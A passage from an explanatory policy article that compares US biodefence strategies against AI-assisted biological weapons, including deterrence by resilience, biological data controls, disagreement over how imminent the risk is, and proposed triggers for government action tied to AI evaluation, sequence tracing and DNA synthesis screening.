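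The medical proposals are also in some tension with the data controls. The Belfer strategy includes a national institute that would gather biological data, develop powerful AI models and keep studying possible threats. It could speed up the search for treatments, but it would probably produce some of the data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. Guerra told Owens that the country could build large "biodata factories" and still limit the most sensitive datasets to legitimate scientists. The institute would be a good place to try this, since it could set its access rules before it produced any data.

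CEPI has already funded rapid development of a vaccine for the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Guerra thinks visible responses like this also help deter attacks, because an attacker who has seen the world contain a natural outbreak will expect a deliberate one to achieve less. The larger American institutions in the Belfer strategy were still only proposals in August.

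### How the three strategies differ

Deterrence by denial means preventing enemies from getting a weapon or achieving their aims with it, while deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation. In the Belfer strategy, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both insufficient for biological weapons, because the tools are spreading, attacks may be hard to trace and some attackers are not states. They propose "deterrence by resilience" instead, arguing that attackers have less to gain if a country can contain an outbreak and recover quickly.

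RAND concentrates on preventing a release, but its strategy overlaps with the Belfer strategy. Guerra uses "deterrence by denial" for the idea that attackers may hold back if they expect a rapid response to limit the damage, which is almost the same as what the Belfer strategy calls resilience. RAND's approach is more useful for deciding which measure would work against which attacker. The Belfer strategy covers much more, including hospital trials and drug supplies, which makes it harder to tell what to do first.

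Resilience may not deter someone who mainly wants to frighten people, since even a small outbreak could do that. Faster detection and treatment would still save lives in an attack, so the measures are worth having even if they do not deter attackers.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's update mainly lists technologies to fund and doesn't distinguish between types of attacker. Some of its evidence is also weak. The commission says controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger weapons plans with AI, but it doesn't name any of the trials. Public trials of written plans and protocols have had more mixed results than the commission suggests.

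Supporters of the strategies also disagree about how close the danger is. Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* describes a world where people can design biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account". Guerra wrote in September that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect people, and that making the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria had required elite scientists with excellent equipment. Guerra's account fits the public evidence better. But RAND expects the hardest defences to take more than four years to build, so waiting until the danger is clear could mean starting too late.

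Other countries' actions affect all of these plans, especially data controls, because a dataset published in one country is available in every other. A country can protect its own people with vaccines even if others do nothing, although it would still benefit from early warnings from abroad. Guerra considers cooperation with China particularly important. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want talks with China on biological risks, but they urge the United States to compete harder with it in biotechnology. That competition could make both countries less willing to share the data and warnings the talks would cover.

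### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Panjabi, who serves on the Bipartisan Commission, thinks governments should decide now which events would make them act. He drew this lesson from the Cambodian case, where an agreed trigger prevented an unnecessary alarm and would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss. In October 2026 he proposed three triggers for AI and biology, each with a matching action:

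| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or uses it in an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing tools to biological design systems |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop synthesisers |

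The triggers depend on what people can do in a laboratory, so an AI model answering a dangerous question would not be enough to set one off. This is sensible, because written tests were poor predictors of novices' results in Active Site's trial. The triggers also resemble the National Academies committee's if-then approach, but with a specific policy attached to each event.

Some of the actions would have to come before the triggers, however. Officials might need tracing tools to recognise an AI-generated sequence in an order, and independent tests to learn that AI had helped a beginner. The triggers are also less precise than sustained spread between people, because "substantially" is vague unless officials choose a number. Before a repeat of Active Site's trial, they could agree how large a gap in results between novices with and without AI would make them act.

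Someone in government also has to watch for these events. The Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S.4363), a Senate bill, would add engineering biology (designing or changing living things for a particular purpose) to the federal biodefence threat assessment. This could give officials a regular occasion to check whether a trigger had occurred, though an assessment doesn't restrict tools or pay for vaccines. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Even if it passes, officials could assess engineering biology without saying much about AI, as the intelligence agencies did with biotechnology in March 2026.
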